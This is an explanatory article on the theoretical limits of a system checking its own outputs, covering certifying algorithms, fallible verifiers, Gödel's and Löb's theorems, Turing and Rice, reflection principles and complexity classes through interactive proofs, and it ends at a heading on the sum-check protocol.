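# Theoretical limits on a system verifying its own outputs

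## What it means for a system to check its own output

Self-verification means that a system judges its own work, or that of another system at least as capable as itself. The problem arises when the work is so hard that no better judge is available. Researchers at the edge of their field have always faced it, and AI models now face it daily. Mathematical logic, complexity theory (the study of how much computation a problem requires) and the theory of agents that reason about themselves all contain theorems about what such a check can establish, the oldest dating from 1931. Some of these theorems rule out a kind of self-check, while others show how a weak procedure can reliably catch the mistakes of a far stronger one.

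Suppose a system factors a 270-digit number, writes a proof of a theorem and drafts a ten-year plan for a city's water supply, and someone asks whether each answer is right. The *generator* is the system, or the part of it, that produces the answer, and the *verifier* is the procedure that accepts or rejects it. The generator and the verifier may be the same.

The factors of a large number are easy to check. RSA-896 is a 270-digit number from a series that a security company published as a challenge to codebreakers. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, reported factoring it on 19 September 2026 with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. The search took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the work of one graphics processor running for thirty years, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*. Anyone can check the result by multiplying the two 135-digit factors, which a laptop does in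 an instant. The check doesn't depend on how the factors were found. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* describes how an engineer posted a factor of a slightly smaller number, RSA-260, and credited "good old paper and pencil". One division confirmed the factor, whether or not that explanation was true.

How hard the proof is to check depends a lot on how the system writes it. A *theory*, in the logician's sense, is a fixed set of axioms and rules for writing formal proofs. Every line of a formal proof is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules, so a short program can check each line without understanding the subject. If the proof is ordinary mathematical prose, the verifier has to fill the gaps, which can take as much skill as writing the proof did.

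The plan is harder to check because there is no calculation to repeat and no set of rules for judging its steps. After ten years, people can see how the plan turned out, but not how the rejected alternatives would have done. If the system rereads its plan, it relies on the same beliefs about rainfall and population that it used to write the draft. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) makes the general point that some false claims are easy to spot because they violate arithmetic or a formal specification, while others take about as much expertise to detect as the right answer takes to produce.

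### Three questions that sound alike

"Is it right?" can mean at least three things, and the theorems about them differ a great deal.

In the narrowest sense, checking an output means determining whether that one output is right. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) argues that programmers should make this easier by having a program deliver a *certificate* with each answer: extra material that makes the answer easy to check. Its first example is a program that decides whether the points of a network can each be given one of two colours so that no link joins two points of the same colour. If the program answers only yes or no, the user has to trust it. A certifying program backs a yes with the colouring itself, and a no with a closed loop made of an odd number of links. Colours have to alternate along such a loop, so the starting point would need both colours.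 The user can check either certificate without knowing how the program found it, or why one of the two always exists.

A broader question is whether the program is right on every input. Testing rarely settles this, because each test needs an input whose correct answer somebody already knows, and nobody can try every input. A formal proof of correctness can settle it, but McConnell and colleagues point out that, strictly speaking, the proof must also cover the processor, the operating system and the compiler. Certificates avoid the need for such a proof of the program, because an output with a valid certificate is right whether or not the program has bugs elsewhere. The user still needs a checker that is correct on every input, but the checker is a much smaller program.

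The third question is whether the system's reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to true conclusions. The other two questions depend on this one, since something has to accept that an odd loop rules out a two-colouring. If the system concludes by its own reasoning that this reasoning is sound, that is little evidence that it is. A theory that contains a contradiction proves every sentence, including every sentence of the form "if this theory proves X, then X is true". Löb's theorem of 1955 implies that, among theories strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, only the contradictory ones can prove all such sentences about themselves.

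An answer to one question can be mistaken for an answer to another. If the system's factors multiply to the original number and its formal proof passes, that is some evidence of general competence, but it doesn't verify the water plan or show that the program would factor the next number correctly.

### A verifier no more capable than the generator

Most of the theorems concern the hard case, in which the verifier has no more knowledge, computation or skill than the generator. For example, it has no answer key, specialist training or much longer running time. A fresh copy of the same AI model, with no memory of writing the answer, fits this case. So does a different model of equal strength, although it may make different mistakes, which can matter a lot.

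Theorists compare amounts of computation by how the number of steps grows with the length of the input. A procedure runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of that length. Long multiplication does. Multiplying two 135-digit numbers takes about 135 × 135, or roughly 18,000, single-digit multiplications, and doubling the number of digits only quadruples the work. Factoring RSA-896 by dividing it by every number up to its square root would take more than 10¹³⁴ divisions, and every two extra digits would multiply the work by ten. Much better methods exist, and RSA-896 has been factored, but no published method for ordinary computers runs in polynomial time. Nobody has proved that factoring must be hard, but the difficulty has held up so far. Paganini (2026), in *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim*, wrote on 30 November that there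 was no public evidence that anyone had cracked RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number of the size that real encryption uses.

Theorists also use an *oracle*, an imaginary black box that answers any question of one fixed kind in a single step. Suppose an oracle could determine whether a number has a factor, other than 1, below any chosen limit. Halving the range with each question would then find a factor of RSA-896 in about 450 questions, with very little other computation. A verifier with this oracle would be more powerful than a generator without it, so proofs about self-checking have to state exactly which oracles each may consult.

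A system's checking procedure can be at most as powerful as the system itself, but it can also be much weaker and still be reliable. Multiplying two factors to check their product takes far less computing power than finding them, and it never errs. The check is trustworthy because it follows the fixed rules of arithmetic, which leave nothing to the system's discretion. These rules are an example of *external structure*, which is anything a check relies on besides the system's own judgement. Other examples are random questions, an opponent or a measured result.

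### What a fallible check is worth

Outside arithmetic and formal proof, most verifiers make mistakes. *Soundness* means that the verifier never, or almost never, accepts a wrong answer. *Completeness* means that it accepts right ones. Either property is of little use alone, because a verifier can be perfectly sound by rejecting everything or perfectly complete by accepting everything. For imperfect verifiers, *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) treats completeness as the share of right answers that the verifier accepts and soundness as the share of wrong answers that it rejects.

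Three numbers then fix how far to trust an accepted answer. Let p be the generator's accuracy, a the rate at which the verifier accepts right answers, and b the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is

p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b).

Suppose the generator is right 60% of the time (p = 0.6), and the verifier passes 90% of right answers (a = 0.9) and 30% of wrong ones (b = 0.3). Out of 100 answers, the verifier accepts 54 of the 60 right ones and 12 of the 40 wrong ones, so 54 of the 66 accepted answers, or 82%, are right. Now suppose the verifier tends to make the same mistakes as the generator, and b rises to 0.8. The verifier then accepts 32 wrong answers, and only 54 of the 86 accepted answers, or 63%, are right. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call the improvement over the generator's unaided accuracy the verifier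 gain. Here it drops from 22 percentage points to 3, even though the verifier still passes 90% of right answers.

The same formula is simpler in terms of odds. A check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by a/b, which is 3 in the first case and 1.125 in the second. If a equals b, the check does nothing. The result also depends heavily on how often the generator is right to begin with. On problems where it is right only 10% of the time, only 25% of the answers accepted by the better verifier are right.

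b has to be measured on the generator's own mistakes, as Han (2026) argues in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, because a verifier might accept 30% of other systems' errors but 80% of its own. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that language models accept their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models.

One possible fix is to keep generating answers until one passes. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) calculates how much this helps. With b = 0.3 and every problem equally hard, a single attempt yields an answer that is both right and accepted 54% of the time, and three attempts raise that to 79%. Further attempts bring it closer to the same 82% as before, which Iyengar calls the precision ceiling. They make it more likely that some answer passes, but they don't make a passing answer more likely to be right.

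Another fix is to check the same answer several times. If the checks erred independently, this would work well: with b = 0.3, three checks in a row would raise the share of accepted answers that are right from 60% to almost 98%. But a wrong answer that has passed one check is more likely than average to pass the next. Han models this by giving each wrong answer its own probability of passing. In one of his examples, half the answers start out right, right answers always pass, and a check catches 70% of errors on average, with a moderate correlation of 0.3 between checks. Five independent checks would give 99.8% accuracy, but with this correlation they give 95.3%, or about twenty times as many failures.

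Repeated checks help less if some mistakes always get through. Suppose the verifier in the worked example has b = 0.8 because it cannot detect five in seven of the generator's mistakes and catches 70% of the rest at each check. If right answers always passed, repeated checks could raise accuracy to 68% at most. However, the verifier also rejects one right answer in ten. If it does so independently at each check, repetition lowers accuracy, because it keeps discarding right answers while the undetectable mistakes remain. Accuracy among the answers that pass every check falls from 63% after one check to 62% after two and 58% after four, which is lower than with no checking. Han's remedy is to use a verifier that makes different mistakes, such as a model from another family or a tool, instead of adding more checks of the same kind.

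### Two opposed intuitions

A common starting point is the hunch that checking an output is easier than producing it. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the standard example of factoring a product of two 1,000-digit primes, and argues that an unreliable AI can still be useful if its answers are far easier to check than to find. The P versus NP question in computer science makes the hunch precise by asking whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. But many problems fall outside that question because checking them is not quick. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will stop.

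The other hunch is that nobody can judge their own work. Lawyers have had this as a maxim for centuries, *nemo iudex in causa sua*, and a Roman imperial decree of AD 376 already barred people from deciding their own cases. Their concern was that a judge with a stake in the outcome would be biased. A system with no stake can still miss its own mistakes, because the gap in its knowledge that caused a mistake also hides it. The maxim is not wholly true, though, since a shopkeeper can catch her own errors by adding up a column of figures twice. Gödel's 1931 theorem, the first to bear on the dispute, supports the maxim, but for reasons unrelated to bias.

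## 1931 to 1962: what a mathematical theory can prove about itself

In the 1920s the German mathematician David Hilbert wanted to prove mathematically that mathematics is reliable. Contradictions had turned up in the new theory of sets, and he found this intolerable. Willard quotes him in *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2020): "where else would reliability and truth be found if even mathematical thinking fails?" Hilbert planned to write mathematics as a formal theory and then show, by elementary reasoning about finite strings of symbols, that no proof in the theory ends in a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Logicians call a theory with no such proof *consistent*.

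A consistent theory can still prove some false sentences, but a proof of consistency would have shown that many of its theorems are true. If a consistent theory with basic arithmetic proves that every number has some property that a program can check, then every number does have it. Otherwise, the theory could also prove a counterexample by calculation, which would make it inconsistent.

The usual test case is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its axioms cover counting, addition, multiplication and induction. Induction is the rule that a property holds for every natural number if it holds for 0 and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n.

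### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel assigned a number to every formula and every proof, so that statements about proofs became statements about numbers. For a theory T, a program can check whether a number n codes a proof of φ in T, and arithmetic can express this property of n. The notation □φ means "some number codes a proof of φ in T". The sentence ¬□(0 = 1), abbreviated Con(T), then expresses the consistency of T.

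By the second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory T does not prove Con(T) if a program can list T's axioms and T contains a modest amount of arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* notes that the theorem needs slightly more arithmetic than Gödel's first theorem, and PA has more than enough. Without the condition that a program can list the axioms, one could adopt every truth of arithmetic as an axiom, but then no program could check a proof.

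Gödel's proof uses a sentence G that T proves to be equivalent to "T does not prove G". To build G, he wrote a formula F(x) meaning "T does not prove the sentence obtained by inserting x into the formula with code number x", then inserted F's own code number for x. If T proves G, that proof is finite, so T can prove by calculation that it exists, which means T proves □G. But T also proves that □G is equivalent to the negation of G, so T proves both G and its negation and is inconsistent. Therefore a consistent T doesn't prove G, which is the main part of the first incompleteness theorem.

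This argument is simple enough to formalise inside T, and Detlefsen (1998) explains in *Gödel's theorems* that the second theorem essentially follows from doing so. T proves that if Con(T) holds, then G is unprovable, and G's unprovability amounts to G itself. If T also proved Con(T), it would therefore prove G, which only an inconsistent T can do.

A proof of Con(T) inside T would have been weak evidence anyway, because inconsistent theories prove it too. The greater loss was Hilbert's plan to justify a strong theory with a weaker, safer one, because if T cannot prove Con(T), then no part of T can either. Gödel was careful at first, and Willard quotes his 1931 remark that there might be finite proofs which the theory could not express. Hilbert insisted in 1934 that the theorem only called for a sharper use of elementary methods. But nobody has found a generally accepted elementary method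 that PA can't express, and most logicians concluded that the original plan had failed.

### Programs that judge programs

Alan Turing proved a similar result about computation in 1936. No program can correctly determine, for every program p and input i, whether p eventually stops on i. If such a program H existed, we could use it to write another program, D. Given a program p, D would use H to find out whether p stops when given its own text as input. D would then loop forever if H answered yes and stop if H answered no. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

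In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice extended this to almost every question about what programs do. He proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has a given property, if the property meets two conditions. It must depend only on a program's behaviour, so that two programs that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. Some programs must also have the property while others lack it.

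A procedure that could always tell whether a program squares whole numbers could also tell whether a program p stops on an input i. It would only need to check a program t that takes a number n, runs p on i, and then returns n². If p stops on i, t squares numbers correctly. If p runs forever, t never returns anything. A perfect detector of squaring programs would therefore solve the halting problem. The same construction rules out a procedure that determines whether any given program is correct, however capable the system that runs the procedure.

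Both results concern procedures that cover every program, always finish and never err, so they don't settle whether one particular program can be verified. A verifier can remain sound by accepting only programs that come with a formal proof of correctness, but it is then incomplete because it rejects some correct programs. The theorems also assume unlimited memory. With a fixed, finite memory, a program either stops or returns to an earlier state, so halting is decidable in principle, though deciding it can take impractically long.

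Turing's theorem gives another way to prove Gödel's conclusion that any given theory leaves some truths unproved. Suppose a theory proves only truths, and proves "p never stops on i" whenever that is true. A program could then decide whether p stops on i by running p on i while searching the theory's proofs for that statement. Since no program can decide this for every p and i, any theory that proves only truths fails to prove some true statement of this form.

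### Löb's theorem

Con(T) rules out a proof of only one particular falsehood, but a user who wants to rely on T needs everything T proves to be true. For a single sentence φ, this requirement is the implication □φ → φ (if T proves φ, then φ). The implication seems weak, because it asserts neither φ nor that a proof of φ exists.

Gödel's G is equivalent to its own unprovability. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether a theory T can prove a sentence equivalent to its own provability. In *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (1955), the logician Martin Löb showed that it can by proving a more general theorem: if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

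His paper lists five conditions on □. Logicians now use three of them, the *derivability conditions*, which PA and similar theories satisfy for all sentences φ and χ:

- D1: if T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- D2: T proves □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ).
- D3: T proves □φ → □□φ.

D1 holds because T can confirm a given proof by calculation. D2 reflects the fact that proofs of φ and φ → χ combine into a proof of χ. D3 is D1 formalized inside T.

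Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. Gödel's method of self-reference supplies a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to □ψ → φ, or "if T proves this sentence, then φ". The rest is a chain of short steps, close to the version in Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*. T proves every line:

1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), by the choice of ψ.
2. ψ → (□ψ → φ), one direction of line 1.
3. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), from line 2 by D1.
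4. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from line 3 by D2.
5. □(□ψ → φ) → (□□ψ → □φ), by D2.
6. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from lines 4 and 5.
7. □ψ → □□ψ, by D3.
8. □ψ → □φ, from lines 6 and 7.
9. □φ → φ, the assumption.
10. □ψ → φ, from lines 8 and 9.
11. ψ, from lines 1 and 10.
12. □ψ, from line 11 by D1.
13. φ, from lines 10 and 12.

Löb pointed out that similar reasoning produces a paradox in ordinary language. Let A be any sentence, and consider "If this sentence is true, then so is A." If we suppose that the quoted sentence is true, A follows. This establishes the conditional, which is the quoted sentence itself, so A is true, whatever A is. The formal version replaces truth with provability, and the step from "provable" to "true" is available only on line 9, where the assumption supplies it.

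The theorem means that a theory T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" only if T already proves φ. T can prove this implication for 2 + 2 = 4, but it is useless there because T already proves the equation. If T doesn't prove φ, it can't prove the implication either, even if φ is true and T never proves a falsehood.

Gödel's second theorem is the special case where φ is 0 = 1, because □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to Con(T). Conversely, Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) note in *Feferman's completeness theorem* that Löb's theorem is in effect a reformulation of Gödel's. If T proves □φ → φ, then T with ¬φ added as an axiom proves that T does not prove φ, which amounts to proving the enlarged theory's own consistency. By Gödel's theorem the enlarged theory is inconsistent, so T proves φ.

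Henkin's sentence is equivalent in T to its own provability, so T proves that if the sentence is provable, it holds. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves the sentence.

### One proof at a time

A mechanical procedure can still check any given proof, and T can reproduce that check by calculation. If a number n does not code a proof of 0 = 1, T proves that it doesn't.

T can even pass from a particular proof to its conclusion, because for each number n and each sentence φ, T proves "if n codes a proof of φ, then φ". Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, credits Gödel with noticing this. If n does code a proof of φ, then T proves φ and hence the implication. If n does not, T proves that by calculation, and the implication follows trivially. Löb's theorem applies to the version without a given n, "if some number codes a proof of φ, then φ". The difference matters to a machine that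 reasons in T and learns only that another machine has proved φ in T. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, describes how such a machine has to fetch the proof and check every line before accepting φ. Work on self-trusting agents later took up this difficulty.

Weaver shows that T also proves the general statement that, for every number g, T proves that g is not a proof of 0 = 1. The argument inside T again has two cases. If g is not such a proof, T proves this by calculation. If g is such a proof, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including that g is not a proof of 0 = 1. But T does not prove Con(T), the statement that no g is a proof of 0 = 1. Deriving Con(T) from the general statement would require assuming that what T proves is true.

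### Artemov's argument that consistency is provable after all

Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, argues that Hilbert wanted to check one proof at a time, and that PA can therefore prove its own consistency. He first made this argument in *The Provability of Consistency* (2019). He accepts Gödel's theorem but disputes what people have inferred from it.

Artemov's *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) starts by describing Hilbert's requirement as an operation that transforms any given proof to show that it contains no contradiction, and a proof that the operation always succeeds. Artemov calls such a pair a *selector proof*. His operation computes, for each n, a PA-proof that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1. A single further PA-proof establishes that the operation never fails.

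The operation relies on partial definitions of truth. Alfred Tarski proved that PA cannot define truth for all of its own sentences. For each k, however, PA can define truth for sentences with at most k alternations between "for all" and "there exists". Given a proof, the operation finds a k large enough for every formula in it. It then builds a PA-proof that the axioms used are true in this limited sense and that each rule preserves truth. Since 0 = 1 is not true, it cannot be a line of the given proof. No single k is large enough for all proofs, so these separate arguments do not combine into one proof of Con(PA). *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) extends the construction to ZF, a standard theory of sets.

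Artemov (2026) argues in *Provability of Consistency* that Con(PA) is too strong a statement of PA's consistency. The axioms of PA also hold in unintended structures that contain infinite "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. In some of these structures, an infinite number satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of 0 = 1", although it corresponds to no real proof. Con(PA) rules out these spurious proofs too, but Hilbert cared only about real ones. The natural reply is that Con(PA), read as a statement about ordinary numbers, means exactly that there is no proof of 0 = 1. Mathematicians read every other general statement about numbers that way, and it is hard to see why Con(PA) should be an exception.

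The philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck raised a more damaging problem on a mailing list for logicians. A theory is "Artemov consistent" if, for every n, it proves that n is not a proof of 0 = 1. *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (Heck 2019) uses Weaver's two-case argument to show that a weak fragment of arithmetic proves that every theory containing basic arithmetic is Artemov consistent, even PA with 0 = 1 added as an axiom. Artemov consistency therefore does not show that a theory is free of contradiction.

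Artemov replied, in a message that Heck reproduces, that this definition was not his proposal. In his 2026 paper, he adds that a consistency proof must also be a sound piece of ordinary mathematics. The two-case argument isn't, because it succeeds even if there is a contradiction. He concedes that excluding such tricks takes an informal judgement, but points out that Gödel's formula needs one too. Under a definition due to J. Barkley Rosser, a proof counts only when no earlier proof establishes the opposite, and many theories can then prove that they have no proof of 0 = 1. Logicians set that result aside because the definition is contrived.

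Gadsby takes no side on the philosophy but determines what selector proofs can prove. T has a selector proof that a theory W is consistent exactly when T proves Con(T) → Con(W). If W is T itself, this condition is "if T is consistent, then T is consistent", which T trivially proves. The result explains why PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA), which Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire had noticed independently.

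Artemov overstates his result when he concludes that it removes a supposed logical barrier to self-verifying AI. The formal part of his proof does not distinguish a consistent theory from an inconsistent one, so the assurance that PA is consistent must come from the informal part, which persuades only people who already accept PA's axioms and rules. PA also still proves □φ → φ only when it proves φ.

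### Adding reflection step by step

People who accept PA usually also believe that what PA proves is true, and they can add that belief to PA as new axioms. A *reflection principle* for a theory T is the statement that whatever T proves is true. Its *local* form consists of the implications □φ → φ for every sentence φ. Its *uniform* form also covers formulas with a variable: for every x, if T proves φ(x), then φ(x).

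Turing, in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), studied the effect of repeating this step. Let T₀ be PA and T₁ be PA plus the reflection principle for PA. T₁ proves that PA is consistent but, by Löb's theorem, cannot prove its own reflection principle, so T₂ adds that principle, and so on. The axioms of all the finite stages can then be combined into a theory T_ω, which is followed by T_ω₊₁. The indices are *ordinals*, which extend counting past the finite numbers. Each successor stage proves the reflection principle for the stage before it, but no consistent stage proves its own.

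Turing found that this process proves every true sentence of the form "all numbers have property P", where a program can check P, at stage ω + 1. But his proof depends on a trick in how the axioms are listed. The program that lists the axioms of T_ω goes through those of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, testing P on 0, 1, 2 and so on as it goes. If it finds a counterexample, it adds the axioms of T_ω₊₁ to T_ω. The rest of the argument can be carried out in T_ω₊₁. If there were a counterexample, T_ω would contain T_ω₊₁ and would prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent. But T_ω₊₁ proves that T_ω is consistent, so there is no counterexample.

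The proof is short and formally correct, but it gives no new reason to believe the sentence. The program lists the intended axioms only if all numbers have P, so a reader would already have to know that to trust the axioms. Pakhomov and colleagues similarly describe the non-standard definitions behind Turing's result and later ones.

Turing conjectured that his progression would eventually prove every truth of arithmetic. In 1962, Solomon Feferman showed that this is false for local reflection but true for uniform reflection. Pakhomov and colleagues give simpler proofs and calculate how many steps suffice. For example, ω + 1 steps along a suitable ordering are enough to prove a true sentence of the form "for all x there is a y such that for all z, P(x, y, z)", where P is a checkable condition.

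That ordering is hard to find. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) notes that uniform reflection yields every truth of arithmetic along certain single paths through the ordinals, but that identifying such a path is harder than identifying the truths themselves. Feferman stressed that this limits what anyone can learn from his theorem. Adding reflection a few times to a theory one already trusts is reasonable and makes the theory stronger, but each step means accepting a new axiom that the old theory could not justify.

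### Theories that do prove their own consistency

The remaining way around Gödel's theorem is to weaken a theory until his argument no longer applies. Stephen Kleene had noticed how to write an axiom meaning "no proof of 0 = 1 exists from the other axioms together with this one". Any theory that includes this axiom proves its own consistency in one line. Adding it to PA produces an inconsistent theory, because the enlarged theory still meets the conditions of Gödel's theorem and yet proves its own consistency.

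From 1993 onwards Dan Willard, a computer scientist at the State University of New York at Albany, built theories that can include such an axiom and remain consistent. Some of them prove that every two numbers have a sum, but not that every two numbers have a product. They can still express "x times y equals z" and prove many facts about it. This blocks Gödel's argument, which requires the theory to prove that numbers large enough to code long proofs exist. Repeated squaring reaches such numbers quickly because it doubles the number of digits at every step, while repeated doubling, which needs only addition, adds one binary digit at a time.

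The theories are strong in other respects. For any consistent extension of PA, Willard can construct a companion theory that proves its own consistency and also versions of all the extension's theorems of the form "every number has this checkable property".

But this consistency covers only proofs by *semantic tableau*, a method that assumes the negation of a sentence and splits it into cases until each one ends in a contradiction. A tableau proof cannot establish a lemma and then reuse it. Willard's 2020 paper shows that the self-referring theories become inconsistent if the method allows "φ or not φ" as an axiom for every φ. This addition doesn't change which theorems can be proved from given axioms, but it makes some proofs shorter, which is enough to cause the inconsistency.

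The limits are stricter for ordinary proofs, which do allow lemmas. Work by Pavel Pudlák, Robert Solovay and others shows that no natural theory can prove its own consistency in this sense if it proves that every number has a successor, meaning that adding 1 to a number always gives another number. Some of Willard's theories do prove their own consistency in this sense, but they cannot prove that every number has a successor.

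Even these theories don't provide evidence of their own consistency. Willard calls a theory self-justifying only if it contains or proves the statement that it is consistent and is in fact consistent. A theory can meet the first requirement simply by including that statement as an axiom, even if the theory is inconsistent. Willard had to prove that his theories were in fact consistent from outside them.

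## 1971 to 1992: when checking an answer is easier than finding it

The theorems of Gödel, Turing and Rice hold even for a machine with unlimited time. They do not apply to the many questions that a machine could in principle answer by trying every possibility. No program can decide whether an arbitrary sentence has a proof in PA, but it is easy to write one that decides whether a sentence has a proof of exactly 100 symbols. The program checks every text of that length. With 50 different symbols there are about 10¹⁷⁰ such texts, so in practice it would never finish. In a 1956 letter, Gödel asked the mathematician John von Neumann how fast the work of such a search has to grow with the length of the proof. From 1971 onwards, computer scientists built a theory around questions of this kind, where a check is certainly possible and the only issue is how much computation it takes.

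### Four classes of problem

The standard example is *satisfiability*, or SAT. A formula contains variables that can each be true or false, and the question is whether some choice of values makes the whole formula true. Take three clauses, where ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not":

(x ∨ y), (¬x ∨ y), (x ∨ ¬y).

Setting both x and y to true satisfies all three, and anyone can confirm this by substituting the values. Now add a fourth clause, (¬x ∨ ¬y). Each of the four possible assignments breaks exactly one clause, so there is no solution. Here a list of the four assignments proves it. With 300 variables the list would have 2³⁰⁰ entries, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and nobody knows a kind of argument that is short for every unsolvable formula. (Formulas with at most two variables per clause, like this one, are an easy special case. The trouble starts at three.)

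*P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. Deciding whether given values satisfy a given formula is in P. *NP* is the class of problems in which every yes has a certificate of polynomial length that a program can check in polynomial time. Deciding whether a formula has a satisfying assignment (SAT) is in NP because the assignment is such a certificate. *coNP* is the class of problems in which every no has such a certificate. Deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable is in coNP because a satisfying assignment proves that the answer is no.

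*PSPACE* is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains both NP and coNP, because a program can try every assignment in turn, reusing the same memory. It also contains questions that alternate between "for every" and "there is". One example is whether, for every x, there is a y that satisfies (x ∨ y) and (¬x ∨ ¬y). There is, because y can be the opposite of x, but no single y works for every x. A long formula of this type describes a game in which two players take turns setting variables, and the problem is to decide which player can force a win. The obvious certificate is a complete strategy, but it needs a reply to every sequence of the opponent's moves, so it becomes exponentially long.

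In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that a program can translate any NP problem into SAT in polynomial time, and Leonid Levin independently found a similar result. An NP problem is *NP-complete* if every NP problem can be translated into it this way. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives another example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity. Someone at Meta has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A program can check a proposed group by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying them all. A fast method would also give fast methods for SAT and tens of thousands of other problems.

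Gödel's problem, deciding whether a sentence has a formal proof of a given length, is one of those problems. It is in NP because the proof serves as the certificate. If P equals NP, a program could efficiently find any reasonably short proof. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven problems, including P versus NP. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) recalls a joke from that year that whoever proved P = NP would collect all seven million dollars by using the result to solve the other six problems.

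### Why a bare yes or no is as hard to check as to produce

Checking a yes-or-no answer takes the same time as computing it, give or take one comparison. Let f(x) be 1 if the right answer to question x is yes, and 0 if it is no. Suppose a verifier receives x and a proposed answer, and accepts exactly when the answer is right. Anyone can then compute f in the same time by giving the verifier x with the answer 1, and outputting 1 if it accepts and 0 if it rejects. Conversely, anyone who can compute f can check a proposed answer by comparing it with f(x). This holds for every f, whether or not P equals NP, so the common description of NP as the class of problems whose answers are easy to check leaves out something important.

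The equivalence also holds for verifiers that make mistakes. If a verifier misjudges the proposed answer "yes" on 5% of questions, the solver built from it gets the same 5% wrong. A system that answers such questions with 60% accuracy therefore can't judge the claim "the answer is yes" with 95% accuracy, unless it has an ability it didn't use when answering.

With four possible answers, three calls to the verifier are enough to find the right one, so finding the answer to a multiple-choice question is also not much harder than checking it. A 135-digit factor has far too many candidates to try, but it serves as its own certificate because division is enough to check it. Not every long answer can be checked this way. The exact number of satisfying assignments of a 300-variable formula has at most 91 digits, and nobody knows how to check it quickly without help.

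Suppose a program reports that a 270-digit number has a factor, other than 1, below 10¹⁰⁰. Checking that answer alone is as hard as solving the problem, but if the program also supplies the factor, checking takes one division. A "no" answer can be checked too, with the full list of prime factors as its certificate. The verifier tests that each factor is prime, which programs have been able to do in polynomial time since 2002, then confirms that their product is the original number and that none is below 10¹⁰⁰. The problem is therefore in both NP and coNP, although, like factoring itself, it appears to be hard.

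### "This plan works" and "no better plan exists"

Suppose a planner claims that a delivery route through 300 towns is shorter than 10,000 km. The route is the certificate, and checking it means adding up 300 distances. If the planner calls the route the best, they are also claiming that no shorter route exists, which is a coNP claim. One shorter route would refute it, but nobody knows a kind of certificate that would always confirm it and be reasonably short.

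If unsatisfiable formulas always had short certificates, NP and coNP would be the same class. Most complexity theorists expect them to differ, and a proof of this would also prove P ≠ NP. Some problems still have short certificates that no better answer exists. For example, to show that a network of pipes cannot bring more water to a city than the present plan does, one can point to a set of pipes whose removal would cut the city off from the reservoirs and whose total capacity equals the planned flow. Such a set exists whenever the plan is optimal.

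When a system reviews its own plan, it can confirm that the plan stays within budget and meets each stated constraint. If it then looks for a better plan and finds none, its search may have missed one. It hasn't shown that its plan is the best unless it also has a certificate like the set of pipes.

### Proof by questioning

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and independently László Babai, let the verifier toss coins and ask questions. This kind of exchange, called an *interactive proof*, can establish claims that have no known short certificate.

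Suppose a prover claims that two diagrams of 1,000 linked points show different networks, rather than the same network with the points renamed. The verifier secretly picks one diagram at random, renames its points at random, and shows the result to the prover, who must say which diagram it came from. If the networks differ, a sufficiently strong prover can always tell. If they are the same, the renamed copy contains no clue about the verifier's choice, so the prover is right only half the time. The chance of answering correctly in all of 20 rounds is then less than one in a million.

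In the general definition, the verifier runs in polynomial time, while the prover may have unlimited computing power and may lie. An honest prover must be able to make the verifier accept a true claim with probability at least 2/3. For a false claim, no prover may succeed with probability above 1/3. Repeating the exchange brings both errors arbitrarily close to zero. The class of claims that have such proofs is *IP*. If the verifier had no random bits, the prover could work out every question in advance and write down the whole conversation as a certificate, so the class would contain only claims in NP.

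For four years it was unclear what else IP contained. Then, in December 1989, Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a way to check the number of solutions of a formula. Within weeks Adi Shamir extended their method to every problem in PSPACE. Both papers appeared in full in 1992.

### The sum-check protocol, message by message

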